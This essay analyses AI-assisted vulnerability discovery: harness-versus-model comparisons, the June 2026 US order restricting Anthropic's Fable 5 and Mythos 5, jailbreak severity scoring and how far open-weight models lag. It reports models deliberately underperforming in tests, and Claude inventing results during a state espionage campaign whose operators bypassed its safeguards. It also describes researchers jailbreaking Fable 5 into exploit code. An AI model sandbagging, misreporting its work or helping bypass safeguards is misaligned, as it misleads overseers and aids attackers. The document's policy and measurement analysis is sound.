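Semgrep, a company that sells code-scanning software, came close to a full two-by-two comparison in *We have Mythos at Home* (2026). It tested models on a single type of flaw, in which an application hands over a record without checking that the person asking is allowed to see it. On a cinema website with this flaw, a customer who changed the booking number in the web address would see a stranger's tickets. Semgrep's own harness lists the places in an application where the flaw could occur and points the model at them. In the other configurations, the model was given a prompt with some advice on how to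 search and had to find those places itself. The results are F1 scores, which combine the share of a system's reports that are correct with the share of real flaws it finds.

| | Coding agent | Semgrep's harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28% | 53% |

Semgrep's harness added 41 points for GPT-5.5 and 25 for Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 led by 8 points without the harness, and GPT-5.5 led by 8 with it. In this comparison, the harness affected scores far more than the choice between two leading closed models.

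The choice of model mattered more when more models were compared. Semgrep ran five open-weight models in one simple harness, and their scores ranged from 17% for DeepSeek V4 to 39% for GLM 5.2. That 22-point difference is nearly as much as Semgrep's own harness added for Opus 4.8. Semgrep did not report a score for GLM 5.2 in that harness, though this figure would matter most to an attacker without access to a closed model.

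Semgrep sells the winning harness, and it warned that the result came from one task, one dataset and one run. The coding agents also differed. Opus 4.8 ran in Anthropic's Claude Code, and the post's author only assumed that GPT-5.5 had run in OpenAI's Codex. Claude Code's score is 32% in the post's text but 28% in its results table.

Semgrep's follow-up, *Grounded or Gamed*, found a smaller advantage. In repeated scans of one code repository, Semgrep's harness with Opus 4.6 found 21% of the known flaws per scan, against 14% to 16% for five other models in simpler harnesses. Over five scans combined, Semgrep's harness found 22%, the same as GLM-5.2, while Kimi K2.7, another open-weight model, found 26%. At least on that repository, running a free model several times did as well as the commercial harness.

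### Nine planted flaws

Riegler and colleagues tested how well a very weak model could find software flaws with the help of a harness. The model had 1.2 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop. They wrote a program of about 550 lines and planted nine flaws of different types in it, along with correct uses of risky functions as decoys. Their full pipeline ran seven copies of the model alongside handwritten search patterns and a fuzzer, a conventional tool that feeds a program large numbers of odd inputs to see which crash it. They had prepared many of those inputs by hand. The pipeline found all nine flaws in about four minutes.

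They then switched off the handmade parts, so the model had to invent its own inputs. None of these triggered a planted flaw, and the model scored 0 of 9. On the easier measure of whether it pointed to a flawed line of code, it scored 2 of 9, and it named the right type of flaw once.

In the successful run, search patterns and handmade inputs accounted for seven of the nine flaws. The only find credited to the model was a password written into the code, which an ordinary search had already found. The experiment therefore shows that a pipeline may need little from its model when its builders already know the flaws, but it doesn't show that a good harness gives a tiny model the abilities of a large one.

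Riegler and colleagues disclose most of this. They developed five versions of the pipeline against the same nine flaws, and one early version scored a false 100% because it read the answers from comments in the code. They tested only one program and used one size of model. In the two-by-two, they tested a weak model with and without the pipeline but did not test a strong one, and they explicitly don't claim that systems matter more than models. They base their argument on the gap between the two configurations, and tuning the pipeline could not have improved the unaided model.

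Harness builders can guard against this kind of tuning. *MetaVul* (2026) describes a program that searches for good harnesses using one set of code, then tests the best ones on code not used in the search and with other models.

### AgentFlow and the ten browser flaws

*Synthesizing Multi-Agent Harnesses for Vulnerability Discovery* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentFlow, which also designs harnesses automatically. AgentFlow proposes a harness that sets the agents' roles, the tools they may use and how they pass on information. It runs the harness against a target program and uses signals from that program to work out which part of the harness failed. Then it rewrites that part and tries again.

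Liu and colleagues first tested AgentFlow on Terminal-Bench 2, with the model held fixed. Riegler and colleagues report that pass rates on the benchmark's 89 tasks ranged from about 20% to 80% across publicly ranked harnesses. *Harness Performance on Terminal-Bench* (2026) reports a smaller spread for Claude Opus 4.6, the model AgentFlow used, with scores of 58.0% in Claude Code and 81.8% in a harness called ForgeCode. AgentFlow reached 84.3%. Even the smaller spread is large, but these are general computing tasks, so it is only indirect evidence of what a harness adds to hacking.

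In the second test, which was closer to a real attack, AgentFlow used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, to find ten zero-days in Google Chrome. Google confirmed all ten. Two were critical and could let an attacker escape the sandbox, which keeps a malicious web page away from the rest of the computer.

The search took seven days on a cluster of 192 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run most AI models), or 32,256 GPU-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2.50 an hour, that would cost about $81,000. A state or a successful ransomware gang could easily afford this, but most amateurs could not. We also can't tell from the ten flaws how much the harness helped without knowing how many Kimi K2.5 would have found with a plain one. An attacker would still have to turn a flaw that could allow an escape from the sandbox into an exploit.

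### Small models on Mythos's flaws

Anthropic had argued for restricting Mythos Preview by citing flaws the model found in widely used software, including one that had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. If free models could find the same flaws, the restriction would deny attackers much less. Aisle, the security company whose operating chief criticised gating, tested eight models on two of the flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, it reported that all eight detected the one in FreeBSD, another operating system. One of the eight models used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

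Aisle had isolated the relevant code first. A penetration tester who reviewed the claims in *Are Mythos Cyber Capabilities Overstated? Yes and No* objects that the models also received hints about what kind of flaw to look for. Mythos had received little more than the source code and a request to find a vulnerability. Even with this help, only one of the eight models fully recovered the harder OpenBSD flaw. In *Ulysses*, similar help more than doubled the system's successes. It broke into 10 of 25 web applications when its developers told it where the flaw was, compared with 4 when they did not.

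Testing models only on flawed code also hides their false alarms. A commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* noted that Aisle's models recognised the flaw in 18 of 18 tests but raised a false alarm in 12 of 18. At that rate, a program with 10,000 functions and one flaw would produce about 6,700 alarms. An attacker could have a harness check each alarm automatically, but checking would then be most of the work.

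Semgrep tested models with less help. For *Needles and haystacks*, it gave five models (three closed and two from open-weight families) the whole file containing each flaw and ran eight tests per model. According to the penetration tester's review, none of them correctly identified either flaw, and they mostly failed even when Semgrep named the function. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings with Public Models* reports that two of the same closed models, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, reproduced the FreeBSD flaw, and that Opus 4.6 also reproduced the OpenBSD flaw, all for less than $30 per file. Since the models were the same, the difference must come from how the two companies set up and scored their tests, or from chance.

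Aisle responded to the objection by arguing that a good harness selects the code itself. It built and open-sourced nano-analyzer, a scanner that works through an entire codebase without anyone choosing the code beforehand. *System Over Model* reports that the scanner repeatedly detected the FreeBSD flaw with models as small as the 3.6-billion-parameter one, and that it found new flaws which FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. This is much better evidence than the original test, although Aisle does not claim to have found the OpenBSD flaw again.

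Two other tests suggest that a good harness can make up for some of a model's weakness at finding flaws. Iozzo's *Harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap* found that open-weight models trailed Opus on harder targets, but that a good harness closed most of the gap. GLM-5.1 matched Opus throughout, and because it shares a base model with the weaker GLM-5, this suggests that post-training made the difference. SRLabs' *Beyond Fable* compared a small open-weight model running on a Mac laptop with Opus 4.6 and another large model on two applications. The small model produced about as many findings, but "only with the right scaffolding", and its findings were not necessarily as accurate or serious.

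### Where the model matters more

An attacker also needs an exploit, and models differ much more in their ability to write one. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 the same 50 known flaws in the part of Firefox that runs web pages' code, with five attempts at each. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that Mythos produced a working exploit in 181 of 250 attempts and Opus 4.6 in 2. Both models used the same harness, so the difference came from the models. But each attempt started from a crash that someone had already found, and Anthropic had removed Firefox's sandbox and other defences. Anthropic also designed and ran the test.

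ExploitBench, a public test built by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, shows a similar gap. According to NIST, the US standards institute, it measures how far a model gets with 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, from reproducing a crash to running code of the attacker's choice. The penetration tester's review reports that Mythos reached the last stage on 16 to 18 of the flaws and GPT-5.5 on 1 or 2, although the two models scored about the same on many other hacking tests. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, an open-weight model released in July 2026, reached the last stage on none, while the best closed models averaged 20. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so this compared the models' abilities rather than what an ordinary customer could have done with them.

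Open-weight models also did badly in *SEC-bench Pro* (2026), which gave agents the type of flaw and the source files to review and asked for an input that triggers the flaw. They succeeded so rarely that the paper left them out of one comparison. Semgrep argues in *Mythos: Bad Takes, Facts, and Fear* that Mythos's biggest advance is in writing exploits, not detecting flaws.

The stronger models didn't need elaborate harnesses to succeed. When Anthropic looked for zero-days with Mythos, it put the target software in an isolated container, started Claude Code, and gave it a paragraph that essentially asked it to find a vulnerability. Claude Code provides tools and a loop, but it is a general coding agent that anyone can use. Cloudflare saw Mythos write code to trigger a suspected flaw, run it, read the error when it failed and try again, which are steps that harness builders otherwise have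 to organise for a model. But when Cloudflare ran other leading models in the same harness, they found "a fair number" of the same flaws, which again suggests that finding flaws depends less on having the best model.

The test's difficulty also affects the result. With both models in Claude Code, Fable 5 beat Opus 4.8 by 4.9 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and by 12.7 points on the harder version 3.0, according to Terminal-Bench. An easy test understates a strong model's advantage, which makes the harness look more important by comparison. Most of the evidence for harnesses comes from finding flaws, while most of the evidence for models comes from exploiting them, so the evidence does not yet show what an elaborate harness adds to a weak model on the hardest exploits.

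### A campaign that combined both kinds of parts

In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025, attackers combined a restricted model with open parts. Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it named GTG-1002. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the operators built their own framework around Claude Code, got past its safeguards, and gave it an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. That work included finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, collecting passwords, moving through networks and sorting the stolen data. People stepped in at only a few decision points. The attackers targeted about 30 organisations and got into a small number of them.

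Independent analysts called the group's mostly open-source tools unsophisticated. The way the operators coordinated the tools was new, as was the number of targets they could attack at once. Claude overstated what it had found and sometimes invented results, so the operators had to check its work. A harness that tested each result automatically would have saved some of that work and could have let the same number of people attack more targets.

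Anthropic could detect the campaign because the model ran on its servers, but some intrusions had already succeeded by then. The group still had its framework and could connect it to another model. How much the group lost would depend on how well that model worked in the framework. Attackers can also divide a task among several models so that no single provider sees the whole task.

### Whether good harnesses are rare

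Supporters of gating answer the evidence about harnesses by pointing out that somebody has to build them. Riegler and colleagues raise this objection to their own experiment. Their pipeline took months of work, and its builders needed to know how different types of flaws behave and how to catch mistakes in their own tests. An ordinary attacker without those skills is left with the small model, which scored 0 of 9. On this view, restricting the strongest models still stops most people, even if a few experts can do without them.

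The objection is right about amateurs, and a strong model may supply some of the skill they lack. According to sysdesign-wiki, Cloudflare used Mythos to build and improve the harness it then ran Mythos in. Restricting such a model may also make good harnesses harder to build. Many of the successes also depended on having the target's source code, which attackers often lack when they target a private company's systems. Even when given the location of the flaw, *Ulysses* struggled with attacks that required logging in or taking several steps.

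Riegler and colleagues reply that policy on AI hacking is mainly aimed at states and organised criminals, who can find or hire the expertise. Everyone else can copy what the experts publish. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (2026) examined the code or instructions of 12 harnesses, including ones from Visa and Cisco. Some do their own analysis of the target, some direct a conventional scanner, and some leave almost everything to the model. Aisle has published nano-analyzer, and Riegler and colleagues plan to release their own framework. IronCurtain's workflows are plain text files, and its author used them to find zero-days with both Claude models and the open-weight GLM 5.1. Someone who downloads one of these harnesses skips the months of work that went into it but may still have to adapt it to the system they want to attack.

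## Measuring what a restricted model adds

An attacker who downloads a harness and an open-weight model already has part of what a restricted model would give him. Before a government restricts a model, it needs to know how much the model would add to what attackers already have. In June 2026 the US government had to make that judgement about Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and there was no agreed way to measure the difference.

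### The June directive

Anthropic released the two models on Tuesday, 9 June. That Friday afternoon, the Commerce Department ordered it to stop every foreign national from using either of them. The order applied to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not check nationality as people logged in, so it switched both models off for everybody but left its other models running.

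Dawn reports that Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers emerging technologies essential to national security. (Whether using a model on a company's server counts as an export is a separate legal question.) Commerce gave no details of its concern in the letter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

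Dawn reported that, according to a person close to Anthropic, government officials had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. Anthropic says that its own staff, the US government, AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours trying to get past the safeguards. None of them had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past them for a wide range of forbidden tasks at once. Anthropic considered Amazon's technique narrow.

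On 26 June Commerce let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, as Fortune (2026) reported, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by Anthropic's count, blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. Testers from Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined both the new safeguards and those in place when Commerce issued the order. Anthropic reports that the testers agreed both were "extraordinarily strong".

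Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports, citing a letter seen by Reuters, that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attached three conditions to lifting the restrictions. Anthropic must look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick said Commerce could bring back the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. None of the conditions specifies a level of capability that would trigger new controls, so other developers could learn little from them about what to avoid. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the administration's approach "volatile" and argues that it undercuts AI safety and governance worldwide.

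### What the model was compared with

Anthropic's main argument against the order was that Fable 5 had given the Amazon researchers nothing they couldn't have got elsewhere. When Anthropic tried the tasks from their report on other models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. If Anthropic is right, the order didn't keep attackers from doing those tasks.

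Seven of those eight models are closed, which makes them a weak baseline. A government that can make Anthropic switch off Fable 5 could also make OpenAI switch off GPT-5.5. If each company points to the other's model as the substitute, each can show that its own model adds nothing, however dangerous both are. Kimi K2.7 is a better baseline because its weights are open and no order can withdraw them.

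Anthropic's comparison also used only easy tasks. Anthropic describes the vulnerabilities as minor, simple and already known, and a test that all eight models passed can't show which model is best. It therefore can't establish Anthropic's claim that the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos. Fable 5 runs on the same underlying model as Mythos 5, so officials could reasonably have worried about what the technique would produce against harder targets. Anthropic also doesn't say in its post which tools each model had or how many attempts each made.

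How much a restricted model appears to add can depend heavily on the test. In April 2026, AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was withholding, and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI was not. Riegler and colleagues report that Mythos Preview scored 68.6% on expert-level hacking tasks and GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%. Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10, a difference that could easily be chance. Judging by these results, withholding Mythos Preview made almost no difference to an attacker with full use of GPT-5.5. But Mythos Preview did far better than GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench, the test of exploiting Chrome flaws, so withholding it was a major limitation for an attacker who wanted to break into browsers.

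### Counting a failed safeguard as harm

Developers set some safeguards to block even requests they believe are harmless. Anthropic calls this a safety margin, and it made the margin for Fable 5 larger than for any earlier model. A jailbreak that gets past only the outer part of the margin may give the user nothing more than some help with debugging. A larger margin makes more of these harmless jailbreaks possible, so a cautious developer can look worse than a careless one if officials simply count jailbreaks.

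Riegler and colleagues found that automated tests can exaggerate the problem further. They made 225 automated attempts to get harmful content from each of two older models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and another AI model judged whether each attempt had succeeded. One of the researchers then read every response judged successful and counted only those with concrete steps that someone could carry out. The Effective Harm Rate is the share of all attempts that met this standard.

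| | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 225 | 225 |
| Successful according to the automated judge | 137 (60.9%) | 90 (40.0%) |
| Actionable content according to a human reader | 103 (45.8%) | 0 (0%) |

The judge was right on three-quarters of the GPT-4o responses it passed and on none of the Claude ones. It scored how fully a model engaged with the request, and it often gave credit to long, neatly organised refusals. A government department that refused to buy any model with a jailbreak rate above 30% would have rejected both models without learning how different they were.

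One person read each response that the judge had passed, once, and the team kept no record of the individual decisions, so we can't tell how often a second reader would have disagreed. The reader skipped the responses that the judge had failed, which might have contained something harmful. Riegler and colleagues therefore had three automated graders score the responses with StrongREJECT, a published set of criteria. Two graders scored every response and rated 42.7% and 44.0% of GPT-4o's responses harmful, against 11.6% and 4.9% of Claude's. The third declined to score 51 responses and, of the rest, rated 13.6% of GPT-4o's and 1.9% of Claude's harmful.

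All three graders put the models in the same order as the human reader, so the gap between the models looks real. The zero is less certain, because StrongREJECT gives credit for partial help whereas the human reader wanted usable steps, and people could reasonably use either standard. Both models were out of date by mid-2026, and the requests covered more than hacking, so we can't use these percentages to judge how safe Fable 5 was. They do show how far an automated score can be from what it is supposed to measure.

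Chu, Li and colleagues (2025) also write in *JADES* that existing methods often misread models' responses. Their method splits a harmful question into smaller ones, scores the answer to each, and combines the scores by weight, so a reply that sounds willing but leaves out the essential parts should score low. Riegler and colleagues cite a study in which AI judges still counted most responses as successful jailbreaks after all the facts were removed and only a malicious tone remained. In another study they cite, jailbroken models' accuracy on reasoning problems fell by as much as 92%.

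Tests can also miss danger. Riegler and colleagues mention small models that looked safe in simple tests but failed against jailbreaks designed for them, so a low jailbreak rate may only mean that the testers didn't try hard.

### Crediting the model with the system's work

Even when a harmful result is real, the model may not have contributed much to it. The Amazon result came from Fable 5, a particular prompt and codebase, and researchers who knew what to ask for. Riegler and colleagues argue that the finding measured this whole combination, while Commerce restricted only the model. Their own planted-flaw experiment shows how misleading it can be to credit the model with the whole result. Using a single score, they would have credited a tiny model with nine finds that came almost entirely from conventional tools.

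A tester can measure how much a restricted model adds by replacing it with a model that attackers already have and keeping everything else the same. In an invented example, a tester makes 200 attempts to produce a working exploit with a restricted model in a good harness.

| Invented example | Number | Share of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The automated judge reports success | 80 | 40% |
| An expert runs the exploit and it works | 30 | 15% |
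| A free model in the same harness, with the same budget, can't produce it | 4 | 2% |

Reporting the 40% would mean counting 50 useless answers as dangerous. The 15% covers only the 30 working exploits, but an attacker could get 26 of those without the restricted model. Only the other four are uplift, and whether they justify a restriction depends on what they do. Four exploits that only get an attacker cheap cinema tickets would not, but a single exploit for software that every hospital uses might.

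### Anthropic's severity scale

On 2 July 2026, two days after Commerce lifted the controls, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). Anthropic is developing it with its Glasswing partners and based it on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. CJS runs from 0 ("informational") to 4 ("critical"), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

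Assessors score a jailbreak on four criteria and add up the scores. Capability gain is how much the jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what his existing tools allow. Breadth is how many targets or kinds of attack it works for. Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill with AI models he needs to turn it into an attack. Discoverability is how easily he can get hold of it.

Capability gain comes first because a score of zero there ends the assessment with a rating of CJS-0. According to Riegler and colleagues, a finding scores zero if a public tool gives an equivalent result in a reasonable time, in an equivalent harness and without extra expert help. Requiring an equivalent harness keeps assessors from crediting the model with results that come from the harness. Anthropic also lowers the score when a jailbreak produces many outputs and only an expert could tell which work.

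Suppose a researcher jailbreaks a closed model and uses it to discover that a cinema's booking page accepts an order for minus two tickets. An open-weight model in the same harness finds the same flaw in an afternoon. The capability gain is zero, so the jailbreak rates CJS-0 even if the technique is widely available online and works every time. The gain would be above zero if the flaw were instead in payment software used by thousands of cinemas and no public model could find it.

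| Criterion | Flaw in one booking page | Flaw in widely used payment software |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0: a free model finds it too | 4: it speeds up even experts, and misuse would do severe damage |
| Breadth | Not scored | 0: the technique works on this one flaw only |
| Ease of weaponisation | Not scored | Low: it takes skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | Not scored | 0: the researcher needed months and has told only the developer |
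| Level | CJS-0 | The total sets a minimum, which assessors may raise |

The payment flaw scores high on one criterion and low on the rest. But Anthropic treats the total as a minimum and lists a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely deployed software as one reason to go higher, so the final level would depend on somebody's judgement. The level could also change even if the closed model stayed the same. If a free model learned to find the payment flaw next spring, the jailbreak would drop to CJS-0. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a notorious flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed it before then would have been serious, but today any scanner can detect it.

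This treatment of public tools is the scale's main advance. An earlier scoring system, described in 0DIN's *Quantifying the Unruly*, rates jailbreaks by their severity, flexibility and real-world impact, but its formula does not account for what an attacker could already do. A drawback of accounting for public tools is that a reader could easily take CJS-0 to mean that the result is harmless, when it means that the jailbreak adds nothing to the available tools.

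Somebody also has to decide which public tools to try, for how long, and what counts as an equivalent result. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon finding scores zero on Anthropic's own scale, which is the verdict the company had argued for while the order was in force. That is a good reason to let somebody else do the scoring, even if the verdict is right. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* raises the same concern and suggests moving the scoring to a body such as OWASP, a software security non-profit that is developing a broader scoring system for AI. The article's author helped found the OWASP project, so he isn't neutral either. Anthropic is also a founding member of the project.

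Resilient Cyber's second criticism is harder to fix by changing who does the scoring. CJS rates the technique but leaves out where the model is running. The same jailbreak is far more serious in an agent that can change a company's live systems than in a customer-service chatbot. CVSS has a similar gap, because it measures how severe a flaw could be regardless of whether anyone is exploiting it or can reach the affected machine. The US cybersecurity agency CISA eventually stopped basing federal patching requirements on CVSS.

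In late November 2026, Anthropic's page still described CJS as an early draft. No revised version seems to have followed, and no government or other developer appears to have formally adopted it.

### Why a developer's test gives a lower bound

A score for capability gain is only as good as the tests behind it, and those tests depend on elicitation, meaning the prompts, harness, tuning and effort that testers use to bring out what a model can do. Let C(*m*, *e*) be the score of model *m* with elicitation *e*. A developer tries some set of methods *E* and reports the best result. Attackers can use methods outside that set, so

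best C(*m*, *e*) for *e* in *E* ≤ best C(*m*, *e*) for any possible *e*.

The developer's result is therefore a lower bound, and the true figure may be much higher. Changing the harness alone moved Claude Opus 4.6's score on Terminal-Bench 2 by more than 20 points. Riegler and colleagues also cite research showing that models can deliberately underperform in tests. The bound holds only if the recorded successes are real. A developer that relied on the automated judge in the jailbreak experiment would have overstated what the attackers obtained from Claude.

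Safeguard tests have the same limit. Testers who spend thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak have shown that one is hard to find, but they can't rule one out, and Anthropic itself expects that someone will eventually find one.

Riegler and colleagues doubt that restricting models is enough, but they concede that the best argument for it is that a developer may not know how much others will get out of its model. It therefore makes sense to start with a few users and watch what they manage to do. If the model turns out to be more capable than expected, the developer can tighten its safeguards or withdraw access. It can't do either once it has published the weights, so Riegler and colleagues want developers to test especially thoroughly how much can be elicited from a model before an open release.

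But the same uncertainty means that a decision about gating can't rest on the developer's test alone. If Anthropic's testers get a model to write exploits for every major browser, that may be reason enough to restrict it. A low score, however, is poor evidence that a model doesn't need restricting, because somebody with a better harness may still succeed where the testers failed. The developer also has a financial stake in the outcome.

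Uplift is harder still to measure, because it is the difference between two scores that may both be too low. Suppose a restricted model scores 60 in testing and the best free model scores 45, an apparent uplift of 15. A better harness for the restricted model might raise its score to 80 and the uplift to 35. More work on the free model alone might instead raise its score to 58 and reduce the uplift to 2. So although each score is a lower bound, the measured uplift could be too high or too low.

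A developer can influence the measured difference by choosing where to spend its effort. It can work hardest on its own model if it wants to show that the model is too dangerous to release, or on the substitutes if it wants a government order lifted. Anthropic argued in April that Mythos Preview could do things no other model could, and in June that other models could match what Fable 5 had done for Amazon. Both claims may well be true, since the first concerned very difficult exploits and the second some simple, known flaws. But Anthropic ran both comparisons and had a stake in the results.

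Riegler and colleagues want developers to publish their capability scores as lower bounds and disclose how they elicited those capabilities, so that others can see what nobody has tried yet. They also want independent testers to have the access and money to go further. Anthropic has promised the US government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for testing. Under an executive order from early June 2026, developers can voluntarily give the government a model up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. Such independent testing would catch some of what a developer misses, but its results are also lower bounds, because attackers may find methods the government's testers never tried.

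## How long open-weight models take to catch up

Restricting a closed model denies attackers less help each time someone publishes the weights of a stronger model. The value of a restriction therefore depends on how soon attackers can download a model as good as the restricted one. Most estimates from 2026 put this open-weight lag at four to seven months for hacking skills. But the evaluators used different tests, and they disagree about whether GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August, has caught up with Claude Mythos Preview.

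### Turning scores into months

To calculate the lag, an evaluator gives an open-weight model and a series of older closed models the same tasks. The evaluator finds the earliest closed model that did as well as the open one, then subtracts its release date from the open model's. If F(*t*) is the best score of any closed model available by date *t*, an open model that comes out on date *T* with score *S* has

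lag = *T* − the earliest *t* for which F(*t*) ≥ *S*.

Developers release leading models only every few months, so an open-weight model's score rarely matches a closed model's exactly. In an invented example, the best closed model scores 40 in January, its successor scores 70 in April, and an open-weight model scores 65 in August. An evaluator could defend any of three estimates of the lag. The formula gives four months, because the April model was the first to reach 65. Measuring from the newest closed model that the open model has overtaken gives seven months, because the open model still scores below the April model. Drawing a straight line between the two closed scores gives about four and a half months, because the line reaches 65 in mid-March.

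The lag also applies only to the level of capability the open model had at release. Attackers who need a slightly more capable model have to wait for the next open release, so their lag is longer.

A lag in months also doesn't measure how much ability attackers lack. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026 and Mythos Preview in April, yet Opus 4.6 produced 2 working exploits in Anthropic's Firefox test and Mythos Preview produced 181. An open model equal to Opus 4.6 would have been two months behind Mythos Preview by date, but it would have lacked almost all of the exploit-writing skill that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview.

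### Tests by the British and American governments

AISI published its first estimate of the lag, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July 2026. The paper covers two open-weight models from Chinese companies, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Both models attempted 70 narrow tasks, such as attacking a web application or working out what a compiled program does. AISI grades these tasks by the experience a person would need. The easiest 18 require a technical background but little knowledge of security, while the hardest 8 require ten years or more in the field. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

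At all four difficulty levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models from four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI then ran the models on the simulated 32-step company network that Mythos Preview had completed in April. The network has about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the leading closed models for hacking. AISI's range of four to seven months therefore fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro, which lagged further behind on this test.

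AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence than the results on narrow tasks because it has only a few simulated networks. It also can't tell why a model stalls. GLM-5.2 may have lacked the hacking skill for the next step or failed to follow a long plan. And the network has no defenders who notice the intruder and respond.

AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months in internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025. The gap seems to have narrowed since, although the newer range comes from only two models and the ranges overlap. AISI warned that it couldn't predict from its result whether open models would repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had just made.

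The open models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, though retrying wouldn't help with a step that V4-Pro always fails.

CAISI, the American counterpart of AISI, tested GLM-5.2 separately and also matched it with Opus 4.6. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) combines several hacking benchmarks using item response theory, a statistical method that comes from the study of exams. It gives each model an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and looks for the values that best fit the results if

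probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*)).

CAISI reports a model's ability on a scale where an extra 400 points makes the odds of solving a task ten times higher. A model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. If a leading model has an even chance at a task, a model 100 points behind it has about a 36% chance.

The scores for individual tests suggest that hacking is more than one ability, although this method treats it as one. CTF-Archive in the table is a set of capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the player breaks into a practice system to retrieve hidden text. The ExploitBench scores give credit for partial progress towards an exploit.

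| | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |

GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos Preview on the puzzles but much worse on the exploits. The choice of test therefore changes how the closed models rank, and could change which earlier closed model an open model appears to match.

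CAISI switched off the closed models' outer safeguards for these tests. GLM-5.2 refused most requests that stated a malicious purpose, but it never refused in ten exploit-writing tasks. Users can also remove the safeguards from weights they have downloaded. An attacker blocked by Opus 4.8's classifiers may therefore do better with GLM-5.2, even though it is weaker. For that attacker, the lag between open-weight models and the closed models he can use may be close to zero.

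Later in July the two institutes tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, ahead of GLM-5.2 at 24.4% but far behind the leading American models at 76.2%. On the 32-step network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the American models.

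Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten runs. Mythos Preview had finished it in three of ten in April, so an open-weight model first completed the attack just over three months after a closed one. By July, however, the strongest publicly available closed model was finishing six or seven runs in ten. The lag looks short if a single success counts as catching up, but longer if the open model has to be as reliable as the closed one.

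### GLM-5.3 against Mythos Preview

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and held back the weights for two weeks. It compared the model with Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Baptista and Chen of Reuters report that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws and confirming that they are real, while Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. Nobody had independently verified these figures, and Z.ai had an interest in reporting good results, but they fit the earlier evidence that models differ less at finding flaws than at exploiting them.

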